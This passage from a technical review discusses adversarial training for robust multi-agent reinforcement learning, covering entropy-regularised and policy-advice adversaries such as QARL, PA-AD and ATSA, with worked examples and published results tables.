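In the second case, the environment carries out a blend of the two actions, $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha\bar{a}$. The effect of the adversary's action depends on the agent's, and Tessler and colleagues show that the best policy may have to be random. In an invented example, a robot has to steer around a pillar straight ahead. Steering ranges from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), the reward is the distance of the blended steering from zero, and α is one half. If the robot always steers full left, the adversary steers full right and the robot drives into the pillar. If the robot tosses a coin between full left and full right, an adversary that cannot see the coin can't reliably cancel its choice, and the expected reward is one half whatever the adversary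 does.

Taking over a teammate behaves more like the second case, although it looks like the first. Liu and colleagues study an attacker that controls another agent with a fixed probability at each step, and they note that this setting lacks the structure behind Tessler and colleagues' method. The victim's reward depends jointly on its own action and the other agent's. In Han and colleagues' matching game, for instance, an agent can't know which action is right without predicting what its attacker-controlled partner will do.

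The choice of learner matters when a task calls for a stochastic policy. A deployed QMIX agent normally picks the action with the highest Q-value, so it can't follow such a policy, whereas MAPPO trains stochastic policies by design.

### Robust policies that may not exist

Training can also aim for a policy that doesn't exist. Han and colleagues first consider a policy whose worst-case return from every possible starting state is at least as high as any other policy's. Their matching game has no such policy. Agents that always choose different actions earn 100 from the second state and nothing from the first, while agents that choose at random earn 50 from either. To do at least as well as both, agents would have to never match in the second state but sometimes match when they see the first. This is impossible because the adversary can show them the first state while they are in the second.

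For a similar reason, a robust equilibrium may not exist. In such an equilibrium, no agent or adversary could do better by changing only its own policy, whatever the starting state. Han and colleagues change the matching game slightly so that matching keeps the team in the first state. An equilibrium for the first state then requires the agents always to match, while one for the second requires them always to differ. The agents can't tell which state they are in, so no policy meets both requirements. An earlier proof by He and colleagues established that an equilibrium exists for teams with corrupted observations, but Han and colleagues point out that it covers only attacks that relabel the states.

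A policy that maximises the worst-case return averaged over the starting states does exist, at least when there are finitely many states and actions. Adversarial training usually aims for such a policy, so its aim is sound. However, the proof gives no method for finding one, and the best policy can depend on the starting states. If the matching game always starts in the second state, a team that always chooses different actions is perfectly robust, but the same team earns no reward if the game starts in the first state.

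Han and colleagues also built an algorithm, RMA3C, that uses gradient steps to train agents and adversaries together. In one of their tests, cooperative navigation, three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. Under attack by a learned adversary, RMA3C had an average reward of −401, compared with −516 for M3DDPG, the best of the three other methods. However, the adversary came from RMA3C's own training, so the comparison resembles pairing each protagonist with its own training partner in a swap test, where overfitting doesn't show. RMA3C also did better under random noise (−390 against −479), but noise is a much weaker attack than a new adversary trained against the finished team.

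Zhang and colleagues had faced the same gap between theory and method in the single-agent case. Their 2020 analysis included no explicit algorithm for finding the most robust policy, and they proposed ATLA's alternating training in 2021.

### What more agents add

The number of possible attacks grows quickly with team size. If the adversary can show each agent ten false observations, it has ten choices per time step against one agent and 100,000 against five. If it can corrupt two of eleven agents, it can choose from 55 pairs. A fixed deterministic adversary shows the team only one of these attacks in each situation.

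A team's weak point also depends on how its members have learned to divide the work. In the matching game, one agent can always play its first action while the other does all the adjusting. Swapping the states for the adjusting agent reduces the return from 100 to 0, but swapping them for its partner has no effect. If the team trains against a fixed adversary that attacks only the adjusting agent, the two agents can exchange roles, so that the attacked agent always plays its first action and its partner adjusts. The return is then 100 with or without the training attack, but 0 if the adversary attacks the partner instead.

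This makes overfitting in a team harder to notice than in the swapped-labels example, where the team fails as soon as the attack stops. A team that performs well both without an attack and under the training attack may still fail completely under other conditions. Lanctot and colleagues found that independent learners overfit to one another's policies, which suggests the same danger, because each agent may rely on habits that its teammates keep only in familiar situations.

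Training against one attack can also leave a team with poor value estimates for actions it rarely tries. On the SMAC map 2s3z, which has five enemies to attack, a living agent has ten possible actions. Five agents therefore have 100,000 joint actions, and a team that faces one consistent attack will try only a small share of them. When a new attack pushes the agents into unfamiliar combinations, the learned values for those combinations may be badly wrong. These errors can directly affect the agents' choices with QMIX, but with MAPPO they would matter only when the team trains again to adapt to the new attack. This effect is an inference from how the two learners work, not a measured result.

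### Letting the adversary learn faster

To address cycling, Liu and colleagues let the adversary learn much faster than the protagonist, which they call *timescale separation*. In its pure form, the adversary trains until it has found the most damaging attack on the current protagonist. The protagonist then takes one small gradient step against that attack, and the adversary trains again.

The invented game shows why this can work. Suppose the team chooses each of its four policies 25% of the time and learns with a step size of 0.1. One step against attack A raises the share of counter-A to about 29% and lowers that of counter-B to 21%. Attack B now does more damage, so the adversary switches to it, and the team's next step undoes most of the change in those two shares. After both steps, counter-A and counter-B are each at 25.5%, ordinary is at 21.5% and cautious is at 27.5%. The team has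 in effect trained on an even mix of the two attacks, although the adversary was deterministic at every step. With more steps, cautious settles at about 97%, and a smaller step size brings it closer to 100%.

Liu and colleagues tested five methods in rock-paper-scissors, and only this one came close to an unexploitable policy. Finding the full best reply before every step usually takes too much computation, so they also propose a less demanding version in which both sides take gradient steps but the adversary's are much larger.

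They prove that both versions approach the most robust policy, and not just a local solution. The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The policies are tables with a separate entry for every state and action, and the gradients are exact.
- The attacker controls another agent. Both sides see the true state, so the proof does not cover corrupted observations.
- The starting states give enough coverage of the states that occur later in the game. SMAC battles all begin in much the same way, so taken literally this condition fails there.
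- The result concerns the average over all the policies produced during training. The algorithm returns one of these at random, not the last one, though Liu and colleagues say that an added regularisation term would extend the result to the last.

The required learning rates are also extreme. Halving the permitted error in the version that needs less computation requires cutting the protagonist's learning rate by a factor of 256 and the adversary's by a factor of 16. In practice, researchers choose the ratio between the two rates by experiment. The proof does support Schott and colleagues' advice to give the adversary more updates per round. Han and colleagues did the reverse in RMA3C, setting the adversary's learning rate to a tenth of the agents'.

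*Taming the Adversary* links instability to fast adversaries. This is consistent with the proof, which assumes that the protagonist takes very small steps and that a budget limits the adversary. Speeding up the adversary without small protagonist steps or an adversary budget may make things worse.

The experiments used two-player games. In Kuhn poker, a very small card game, the adversary's best reply can be calculated exactly. Training against that reply converged fastest and produced the least exploitable policies, and the version that needs less computation came close when the adversary learned fast enough. In RoboSumo, where simulated legged robots wrestle, Liu and colleagues trained each protagonist for 30 million time steps, then froze it and trained a new attacker against it for 20 million. Protagonists trained with a fast-learning adversary held the new attackers to lower scores than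 those trained with an adversary that learned at their own speed. They also did better than protagonists trained by self-play (against copies of themselves) or fictitious play (against an average of past opponents).

Liu and colleagues also varied the attacker's budget, which is the probability that it controls the other agent at each step. They don't name the game for these results, but it appears to be RoboSumo. The scores below are the attacker's, so lower is better for the protagonist.

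| Budget in training | Attack budget 0.3 | Attack budget 0.7 | Attack budget 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

A protagonist trained against a weak attacker lost much of its protection against an attacker with full control. One trained against an attacker with full control gave up only 0.06 against the weakest attacker. In this test, overestimating the attacker's budget was much safer than underestimating it.

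## Adversaries that choose their attacks at random

In the invented game, training against a mix of attacks A and B taught the team the cautious policy, but only if the mix was close to even. A learned adversary has to learn how often to use each attack, and the standard objective doesn't reward it for mixing them. Researchers have tried two changes to that objective. One rewards the adversary for being unpredictable, and the other trains the protagonist against a distribution of adversaries and scores it on its bad episodes. The main studies of both ideas trained single agents, not teams.

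### Why random noise is a weak attack

The simplest random attack is undirected noise, such as a random error added to every observation regardless of what the agent is about to do. Most of the change that noise makes hardly matters. If an observation has 96 features, as in Lin and colleagues' SMAC experiment, the part of a random change that lies in the most harmful direction is typically only about a tenth (1/√96) of the change's total length.

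*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) compares agents' normalised returns under noise and under a learned attack, using three simulated robots. The learned attack came from new adversaries trained against each frozen agent.

| Robot | Training | No disturbance | Noise in actions | New adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | No adversary | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
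| Hopper | One adversary | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Half-Cheetah | No adversary | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Half-Cheetah | One adversary | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| Walker2d | No adversary | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Walker2d | One adversary | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.34 |

The Half-Cheetah agent that trained against one adversary coped with noise perfectly well, yet it lost about three-quarters of its return to a new adversary. An agent's score under noise is therefore a poor guide to its worst-case performance. (The Walker2d scores varied a lot between runs, so small differences there mean little.)

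An adversary that chooses its attacks at random with fixed probabilities is more dangerous than noise because the attacks it chooses from are damaging. But it can't adjust those probabilities, so even a well-chosen mix of attacks can become a poor one once the protagonist changes its behaviour.

A learned stochastic adversary avoids this by changing how often it uses each attack as the protagonist learns. To keep it from settling on a single attack, its reward has to include something besides harm to the protagonist.

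### The entropy bonus and its temperature

The usual addition is a bonus for *entropy*, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is and is highest when all choices are equally likely. Suppose the adversary makes one choice, picking attack $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the team's expected return under that attack is $J_i$. The adversary minimises

$$\sum_i p_i J_i - \tau H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

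The first term is the team's expected return and $H$ is the entropy. The *temperature* τ sets how much return the adversary will give up for a more even spread. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one attack to another must leave the total unchanged, so $J_i + \tau(\ln p_i + 1)$ has to be the same for every attack. Solving for $p_i$ gives

$$p_i = \frac{e^{-J_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-J_k/\tau}}$$

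The probability of an attack is thus proportional to exp(−team return ÷ temperature). As the temperature approaches zero, the adversary almost always chooses the most damaging attack. At very high temperatures, it chooses almost uniformly. In a longer task, the same rule applies at every time step, with $J_i$ replaced by the long-run value of making that attack now, including later entropy bonuses.

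The temperature is measured in the same units as the return, so if every reward is doubled, the temperature must be doubled too to keep the same behaviour. A temperature of 0.1 may be high for one task and negligible for another.

Up to a constant, the entropy bonus is a penalty for departing from uniform choice. If the reference distribution is $p^0$ instead of uniform, the rule becomes $p_i \propto p_i^0 e^{-J_i/\tau}$, which gives plain noise from $p^0$ at high temperature and a worst-case attack at low temperature. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) points out that most robust training limits the size of each perturbation and assumes the worst within that limit. This makes it hard to represent Gaussian noise, where an error of any size is possible but large ones are rare. A penalty for departing from a reference distribution helps with this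 problem. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, 2025) also treats adversarial learning as a problem with soft constraints.

### How much randomness the two-attack game needs

Suppose the team in the invented game has learned counter-A, which wins 90% of games against attack A and 10% against attack B. The rule gives attack B a probability of

$$p_B = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.8/\tau}}$$

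where 0.8 is the difference between the two win rates. The team then moves to its best reply to the new mix.

| Temperature | Probability of attack B | Counter-A's win rate | Team's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9997 | 10% | Counter-B |
| 0.4 | 0.88 | 20% | Counter-B |
| 1.57 | 0.625 | 40% | Counter-B and cautious about equal |
| 3 | 0.57 | 45% | Cautious |

Counter-B wins $0.1 + 0.8p_B$ of its games and the cautious policy wins 0.6, so the team moves to the cautious policy only if $p_B$ is below 0.625. That requires a temperature above $0.8/\ln(5/3)$, or about 1.57. At a temperature of 0.4, the adversary uses attack A in about one game in eight, which is not enough variety to stop the team from switching from one narrow counter to the other.

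A temperature of 1.57 is very high for this game because it makes the largest possible entropy bonus about 1.09, more than the difference between winning every game and losing every game. The adversary also does much less damage. Counter-A wins 40% of its games instead of the 10% it would win against a purely destructive adversary.

Once the team has learned the cautious policy, even a small temperature is enough to keep it there. The team wins 60% of the time against either attack, so at any temperature above zero the adversary chooses each attack half the time, and the cautious policy remains the best reply. Without the entropy bonus, the adversary could use A every time, and the team would switch back to counter-A.

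The threshold of 1.57 applies to a team that switches immediately to its best reply. A team that learns in small steps averages over recent attacks, as in Liu and colleagues' method, and may need less randomness.

The two-attack game also makes high temperatures look safer than they are, because both of its attacks are harmful. Suppose the adversary can also choose any of 98 perturbations that do nothing. At a temperature of 1.57, about 98% of its choices against counter-A are harmless. The team's best reply is the ordinary policy, which wins 93% of its games against this adversary but only 30% against either real attack. At a temperature of 0.1, attack B still gets 80% of the probability, and the team learns counter-B. No temperature in this larger game takes the team from counter-A to the cautious policy in one step, because any temperature high enough to balance the two attacks sufficiently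 also makes them too rare for the cautious policy to be the best reply.

Changing the temperature during training can avoid this problem. The team can start against a very random adversary and learn the ordinary policy. If the temperature then drops to 0.05, the adversary concentrates on A and B, using them equally because the ordinary policy is equally weak against both. The cautious policy is now the best reply, so the team learns it and keeps it. This works only if the two attacks are about equally effective. If the ordinary policy won only 20% of its games against B, the adversary would choose B 88% of the time at that temperature, and the team would learn counter-B.

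### Lowering the temperature during training

Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, trained single simulated robots against an adversary that acted fairly randomly at first and more purposefully over time. The Q in the method's name, QARL, stands for *quantal response equilibrium*, a concept from economics in which both players follow the exponential rule above and therefore sometimes make inferior choices. As both temperatures approach zero, this equilibrium becomes an ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

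Each of the 200 rounds of training has four steps:

1. The algorithm draws several temperatures from a gamma distribution, a bell-like curve over positive numbers.
2. With the protagonist frozen, the adversary plays and learns at each of these temperatures.
3. With the adversary frozen, the protagonist plays and learns at the same temperatures. Both networks receive the current temperature as an input.
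4. The algorithm shifts the distribution towards low temperatures. It limits the size of the shift, and it keeps the protagonist's expected return above a threshold set for each robot.

The fourth step makes the schedule depend on how well the protagonist is doing. On a hopping task, the temperature fell while the return was above a threshold of 5 and rose or stayed level when it was below. If the shift was too small, the adversary was still fairly random at the end of training, and if it was too large, the adversary changed faster than the protagonist could adapt.

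Reddi and colleagues start the average temperature at 0.05 and intend it to end at 0.001. They describe the starting adversary as completely irrational, but the exponential rule gives purely random choices only at infinite temperature. How random the adversary was at 0.05 depends on how much its possible actions differed in value.

They used 15 control tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, including balancing a pole, hopping and running on four legs. The adversary pushed parts of the robot, usually hard. After training, they froze each protagonist and trained a new adversary against it. They also changed properties such as mass and friction and measured the return with no adversary. Except for CAT's adversary, all the methods used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that already includes an entropy bonus. The table shows changes relative to SAC with no adversary.

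| Method | How the adversary trains | Performance | Robustness to altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | Full strength throughout | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| MixedNE-LD | Full strength, with noise added to the learning updates | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| CAT | Force limit rises on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force Curriculum | Force limit rises when the protagonist does well | −14.7% | −3.3% |
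| QARL | Temperature falls when the protagonist does well | +4.2% | +48.7% |

QARL was the only adversarial method that did better than training without an adversary on the first measure, and its advantage there was small compared with its large advantage under altered conditions. Reddi and colleagues describe the first measure as the return against the new adversary, but they also blame the other methods' losses on poor "nominal performance", so it isn't entirely clear what it measures. If it is the return under attack, full-strength adversarial training left these robots slightly worse at withstanding attack than ordinary training did.

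In another task, a four-legged robot had to walk through a maze while the adversary blew wind at it from the side. Training with RARL converged to a poor policy. With QARL, the robot learned to anchor one leg to the ground and walk with the others, and it could withstand wind four times as strong as in training.

### A distribution over adversaries and a lower quantile

Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Adversarial Training Towards Policies with Improved Robustness*, also trained single agents, but they started from two faults in the usual objective. The search for the worst adversary may fail, and then the protagonist trains against a weak one and looks more robust than it is. They call this over-optimism. The permitted set may also include adversaries that would never occur in practice, and preparing for those reduces performance, which they call over-pessimism. They observe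 that the two errors do not cancel out.

Their method replaces the single worst adversary with a worst-case distribution over adversaries. It trains the agent to raise a lower quantile of its return, such as the return it exceeds in 90% of episodes, instead of the average. The quantile matters because a random mix of attacks does no more damage to a fixed policy on average than the single worst attack, so a distribution alone would add little to the formal objective.

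If the adversary in the invented game uses attack A in 80% of games and attack B in the rest, training on the average return selects counter-A. Training on the 10th percentile selects the cautious policy instead. When a policy's win rate against an attack is counted as its return in those games, counter-A's return at the 10th percentile is 10%, while the cautious policy's is 60%. But if the adversary used B in only 5% of games, those games would fall below the 10th percentile, and training on it would also select counter-A.

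The idea has precedents in RARL and in image classification. Pinto and colleagues justified RARL's adversary as a way to train on the worst share of outcomes, since it steers the robot into bad episodes, and a stronger adversary corresponds to a lower percentile. Dong, Hsu and colleagues make the percentile explicit, so it no longer depends entirely on the adversary's strength. For image classification, Dong, Deng and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* that training a classifier on one specific attack gives unreliable protection against others.

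Dong, Hsu and colleagues report that their method produced more robust policies than existing methods throughout extensive experiments. They also offer a simplified version that needs less computation and, they report, performs almost as well. These results support combining a distribution with a quantile, but attributing the improvement to the randomness would require comparing the same distribution with and without the quantile, because the quantile alone could make a policy more cautious.

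### Randomness, easier training or a weaker opponent

QARL's results have three possible explanations. Random attacks may prevent overfitting, or they may make training easier, so that the protagonist improves more before the attack becomes severe. A random adversary is also weaker at any given force limit, which would help if many of the adversaries were too strong to begin with.

Reddi and colleagues favour the first explanation. They introduced the entropy bonus to simplify a difficult optimisation problem and intended the adversary to be almost deterministic by the end. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) independently supports this explanation. It finds that standard training tends to produce policies with high returns that are easy to attack, while adversarial training tends to produce more robust policies with lower returns.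 It attributes this trade-off to the strongest adversaries, which make the problem much harder for gradient methods to solve.

Force Curriculum is the best available test of the weaker-opponent explanation. It uses nearly the same automatic scheme as QARL but starts with a weak adversary instead of a random one. If a gentle start were all that mattered, the two methods should have done about equally well, but Force Curriculum did far worse on both measures. This is fairly good evidence that *how* the adversary is weakened matters, though it isn't conclusive, because a schedule that suits temperatures may not suit force limits. In the maze, Force Curriculum was also the only method besides QARL that sometimes coped with the strongest wind.

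MixedNE-LD adds randomness to the learning updates, not to the choice of attacks. It improved robustness to altered conditions by 20.0%, twice as much as RARL but less than half as much as QARL, so adding noise to the learning process does not reproduce QARL's result. Reddi and colleagues also compared simpler temperature schedules on two locomotion tasks, including a steady linear decrease and a version that draws only one temperature per round. These tests compare ways to lower the temperature, and the adversary is random at first in all of them.

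The main results lack the most important comparison, which is with a learned adversary that is deterministic throughout. RARL's adversary in these experiments was itself a SAC policy with an entropy bonus. Its temperature started at 0.005, and the algorithm then adjusted it automatically to keep the policy's entropy near a target. QARL started at ten times RARL's initial temperature and was meant to finish well below it. The results therefore compare two ways of managing randomness.

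An earlier study, *Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Ada, Ugur and Akin, 2021), did compare training with and without the entropy bonus. Ada, Ugur and Akin trained a simulated Hopper with a torso mass of about 3.5 and tested it with masses from 1 to 9. Without the bonus, none of their adversarial methods could handle a mass of 8 or 9. With it, their best agents scored 3423 at a mass of 8 and 3283 at a mass of 9, about the same as the 3253 that an agent trained without the bonus scored at a mass of 4.

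One weakness of the comparison is that the protagonist also received the bonus, so its own exploration could explain the gain. Ada and colleagues have a partial check on this. Giving the bonus to an agent trained without an adversary made a negligible difference in one gravity test and no improvement in the others. The second weakness is that they chose which saved version of each agent to test according to how far the robot's body differed from the original, and they tested without an adversary. The experiment therefore shows better adaptation to a heavier body, but it doesn't show a smaller overfitting gap.

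Four further experiments would help to separate the explanations:

- Hold the temperature constant at several levels, including zero. This would test whether randomness helps without a gradual start.
- Match a random adversary with a deterministic one that does the same average damage to the same protagonist, by lowering the deterministic one's force limit. If the random one still produces a more robust protagonist, weakness cannot be the reason.
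- Give only the adversary an entropy bonus and leave the protagonist's training unchanged.
- Swap adversaries between training runs, as Vinitsky and colleagues did, to measure overfitting directly. A higher score against a new adversary could also come from a protagonist that is better at the task in general.

Teams add a further difficulty because the adversary's random choices are spread over many more possible attacks. Suppose one false observation out of ten cuts a team's win rate from 90% to 10% and the others have no effect. The adversary will choose the harmful one more than half the time if the temperature is below about 0.36. If it attacks five agents at once, with ten false observations for each, and only one of the 100,000 combinations is harmful, the temperature has to be below about 0.07 for the same to hold. A team's adversary therefore needs either a much lower temperature,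 which brings back the risk of cycling, or some guidance about which combinations are worth trying. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines a random adversary with information about the protagonist's policy.

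## Policy advice for the adversary

An adversary that corrupts observations has far more perturbations to choose from than outcomes it can cause. Lin and colleagues' SMAC agent had an observation with 96 features. Even an adversary that only moves each feature up or down by the full budget has 2⁹⁶ options, or about 8 × 10²⁸. A SMAC agent typically has only ten or so actions, so huge numbers of perturbations lead to the same action, and many don't change what the agent does at all. An adversary that searches directly for perturbations, like the one Zhang and colleagues trained in ATLA, has to find the few useful ones by trial and error.

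*Policy advice* splits this search in two. One part of the adversary, the *director*, chooses an action to provoke. Another part, the *generator*, finds a small perturbation that provokes it. The director needs trial and error because the harm from a bad action may only appear many steps later, but it has few actions to try. The generator has to handle all 96 features, but it can calculate how to change them from the protagonist's network. The simplest method takes a single gradient step towards the target action $a^*$:

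$$\hat{o} = o + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_o \log \pi(a^* \mid o)\right)$$

The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each feature makes the target action more likely, and the generator moves every feature by the full budget ε in the direction that does. Iterative versions take several smaller steps and clip the result to stay within the budget.

In policy advice, the director gives the generator a suggestion meant to harm the protagonist, which receives only the corrupted observation. This is easy to confuse with action advising, in which an experienced teacher suggests actions to a learner so that it improves faster.

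Lin and colleagues' attack already used this division of labour, but against a team that had already been trained. Using it during training requires a director and a generator that adapt as the protagonist learns.

### PA-AD, the single-agent forerunner

In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) developed the director-and-generator attack for single agents and named it PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director). Its "actor" is the generator. Showing an agent a false state $\hat{s}$ has the same effect as replacing its action probabilities $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$ with $\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})$, so an adversary can look for the most harmful change in those probabilities and then for a false state that produces it. In an Atari game, the false state is a whole image, but the agent has at most 18 actions.

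Each time step of PA-AD has four parts:

1. The director sees the true state and gives its advice.
2. The generator searches within the budget for a false state that carries out the advice.
3. The agent acts on the false state, and the environment moves on from the true one.
4. The director records the agent's reward with the sign reversed, and learns from it with any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

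The form of the advice depends on how the agent chooses actions. If the agent always takes its highest-rated action, the director specifies a target action, and the generator makes that action's rating exceed the highest rating among the other actions by as much as it can. If the agent chooses at random from its policy, the director gives a direction, a list of numbers, one per action, that add up to zero. For example, (−1, 0, 1) means moving probability from the first action to the third. The generator then shifts the agent's probabilities as far in that direction as the budget allows.

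Pushing as far as possible is the right rule because the agent's expected return in a state is an average of its action values, weighted by the action probabilities. Moving the probabilities along a straight line changes that average at a constant rate. If a small step in some direction lowers the return, a larger step in the same direction lowers it more, so the director only has to learn the direction.

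In the fourth part, the director learns from the result of its advice, whether or not the agent took the advised action. Suppose an agent wins 90% of the time when left alone. One action would cut this to 10%, but the generator can provoke it in only 10% of attempts. Another would cut it to 50%, and the generator can always provoke it. Advising the first action leaves the agent winning 82% of the time, compared with 50% for the second, so the second is much better advice. A director trained as if its advice always worked would choose the first.

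Sun and colleagues prove that an optimal director, combined with the generator, produces the most damaging attack possible within the budget. The result assumes that:

- the agent's policy is fixed;
- the adversary knows that policy, so the attack is white-box;
- the generator solves its search problem exactly;
- the director finds the optimal solution to its own learning problem.

The second assumption is easy to meet in adversarial training because the same researchers own both networks. The first fails as soon as the protagonist resumes learning, and the last two hold only approximately for neural networks.

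### Advice against direct search

The best evidence on how much policy advice helps the adversary comes from Sun and colleagues' attacks on undefended agents. They compared PA-AD with direct search and with heuristic attacks, most of which follow gradients without planning ahead. The table gives the agents' average rewards, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Task | Observation | No attack | Strongest heuristic attack | Direct search | PA-AD |
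|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Image | 96 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | Image | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| Seaquest | Image | 10,650 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Hopper | 11 numbers | 3,167 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 17 numbers | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| Half-Cheetah | 17 numbers | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 numbers | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Direct search did little damage in Boxing and Pong, even though it trained for as many steps as PA-AD. Among the robots, PA-AD had its largest lead on Ant, whose observations have the most dimensions. Both results fit the argument that direct search works poorly when observations have many dimensions.

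Access to gradients explains part of the difference, however. PA-AD uses the agent's network and direct search does not, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. In Seaquest, a heuristic attack with gradients and no director did almost exactly as well as PA-AD. The director's long-term planning made a clearer difference in Boxing. In Half-Cheetah, direct search found a stronger attack than PA-AD. An optimal director would have done at least as well as direct search, so the trained networks fell short of the optimum assumed in the proof.

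Sun and colleagues then trained agents with PA-ATLA, a version of ATLA that uses PA-AD as the adversary in place of direct search. They tested each trained agent under both types of learned attack, so the comparison is directly relevant to overfitting. The final column averages results over five attacks, including random noise and two heuristic attacks.

| Robot | Training | Direct-search attack | PA-AD attack | Average of five attacks |
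|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | ATLA | 1,772 | 1,232 | 2,245 |
| Hopper | PA-ATLA | 1,529 | 2,521 | 2,704 |
| Walker | ATLA | 3,663 | 1,224 | 3,178 |
| Walker | PA-ATLA | 3,450 | 2,248 | 3,563 |
| Half-Cheetah | ATLA | 5,058 | 2,576 | 4,879 |
| Half-Cheetah | PA-ATLA | 4,872 | 3,840 | 5,223 |
| Ant | ATLA | 3,765 | 220 | 3,745 |
| Ant | PA-ATLA | 3,694 | 2,986 | 4,326 |

On all four robots, each agent did better than its rival against the type of attack it had trained with. PA-ATLA agents scored only 2% to 14% less than ATLA agents under direct search, but ATLA agents did far worse than PA-ATLA agents under PA-AD. The lowest score across the five attacks was also higher for PA-ATLA on every robot, so training with advice improved the worst case in these tests. However, an agent can still specialise in one way of searching for attacks.

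The ATLA results also show that a stronger search for attacks can lower an apparently good score. Zhang and colleagues' best Half-Cheetah agent scored 4806 under the strongest attack they found, but PA-AD reduced its score to 2576 with the same budget.

### From one agent to a team

A team's director has to advise on several agents at once. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, which is far fewer than the possible perturbations of their five observations but still too many to try one by one. If the director has a separate set of values for each agent, it needs only 50 values in a given situation.

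*Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks* (2023) adapts both ATLA and PA-AD to teams. In its version of PA-AD, the director receives the true state and recommends an action for each agent. The generator then uses gradients to corrupt the observations. The director's reward is the negative of the team's reward, so it can sacrifice one agent's immediate reward or leave an agent alone, whichever lowers the team's total more.

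The single-agent argument is weaker for teams for two reasons. PA-AD's proof, like the earlier proofs about deterministic attacks, does not account for memory, which most SMAC agents have. The value of provoking an action also depends on how the teammates respond. If one agent's retreat is disastrous only because the others keep advancing, it may become harmless once they learn to retreat too. The director then has to relearn its advice, even if the generator can still provoke a retreat.

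### ATSA's stochastic director

Zhou, Liu, Zhou and Guo designed ATSA (Adversarial Training with Stochastic Adversary) to deal with two faults they see in earlier adversarial training. Protagonists often overfit to the perturbations they train against, and adversaries don't use what is known about the protagonist's policy. ATSA addresses the first fault with a random director and the second with policy advice.

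The Stochastic Director, or SDor, learns to lower the team's expected reward while keeping the entropy of its own policy high. The generator, STor (SDor-guided generaTor), corrupts the observations to follow the director's advice. An additional loss measures how far the generator's change to an agent's policy differs from the change the director advised. Without this loss, a good director could appear ineffective because the generator was too weak to carry out its advice.

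The adversary also trains online, alongside the protagonist, so the team does not spend its whole training facing an attack designed for an earlier version of itself.

ATSA takes its division into director and generator from PA-AD. *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (2020) had already trained a single-agent adversary to lower reward while keeping entropy high. ATSA applies both ideas to a team's observations.

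### One step with three actions

An invented example shows how the parts fit together. A SMAC agent can attack, hold its position or retreat. The team goes on to win 90% of the time if the agent attacks now, 60% if it holds and 30% if it retreats. The generator has three perturbations within its budget, each of which changes the agent's action probabilities:

| What the agent sees | Attack | Hold | Retreat | Team's chance of winning |
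|---|---|---|---|---|
| True observation | 80% | 15% | 5% | 82.5% |
| Enemies look farther away | 50% | 30% | 20% | 69% |
| A teammate seems to be missing | 10% | 70% | 20% | 57% |
| Its own health looks low | 20% | 20% | 60% | 48% |

If the director advises a retreat, the generator compares the perturbations and chooses the false health reading, which makes a retreat most likely. A simple loss for this step, chosen for this example and not ATSA's own, is the negative logarithm of the target action's probability. It is 3.00 with the true observation, 1.61 with either of the other perturbations and 0.51 with the false health reading. If the director advises holding, the generator hides the teammate. If it advises attacking, the generator does best to leave the observation unchanged.

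In the long run, the team therefore wins 48% of the time if the director advises a retreat, 57% if it advises a hold and 82.5% if it advises an attack. With a temperature of 0.1, the exponential rule for entropy-seeking adversaries gives probabilities of about 70% for retreat, 28% for hold and 2% for attack. The team then wins 51.3% of the time on average, compared with 48% if the advice is always to retreat. The adversary does about three percentage points less damage, but the agent has to practise against a second adversarial attack, the advice to hold, in more than a quarter of its visits to this situation.

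If the agent learns to ignore a false health reading, that attack stops working, and the director shifts towards advising the agent to hold.

The perturbations in the example vary because the director draws one target action at a time. If it instead passed all three probabilities to the generator, and the generator produced the single perturbation that came closest to matching them, the result would be the false health reading every time. The adversary as a whole would then be deterministic, even though the director's policy would have high entropy.

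### Why advice and randomness work well together

Harmless perturbations are a problem for an adversary that randomises over perturbations directly. With 98 of them added to the earlier two-attack game, the adversary could not move the team from counter-A to the cautious policy in one step at any temperature.

A director that randomises over actions would treat all 98 harmless perturbations as one option, since they all leave the agent's action unchanged. If attacks A and B each cause a different action, the director has three options. Any temperature above about 1.1 then makes the cautious policy the team's best reply. Even at very high temperatures, the harmless option gets only about a third of the probability. A temperature of 1.1 is still high for a game with returns from 0 to 1, but policy advice does stop the number of harmless perturbations from diluting the probability of an attack.

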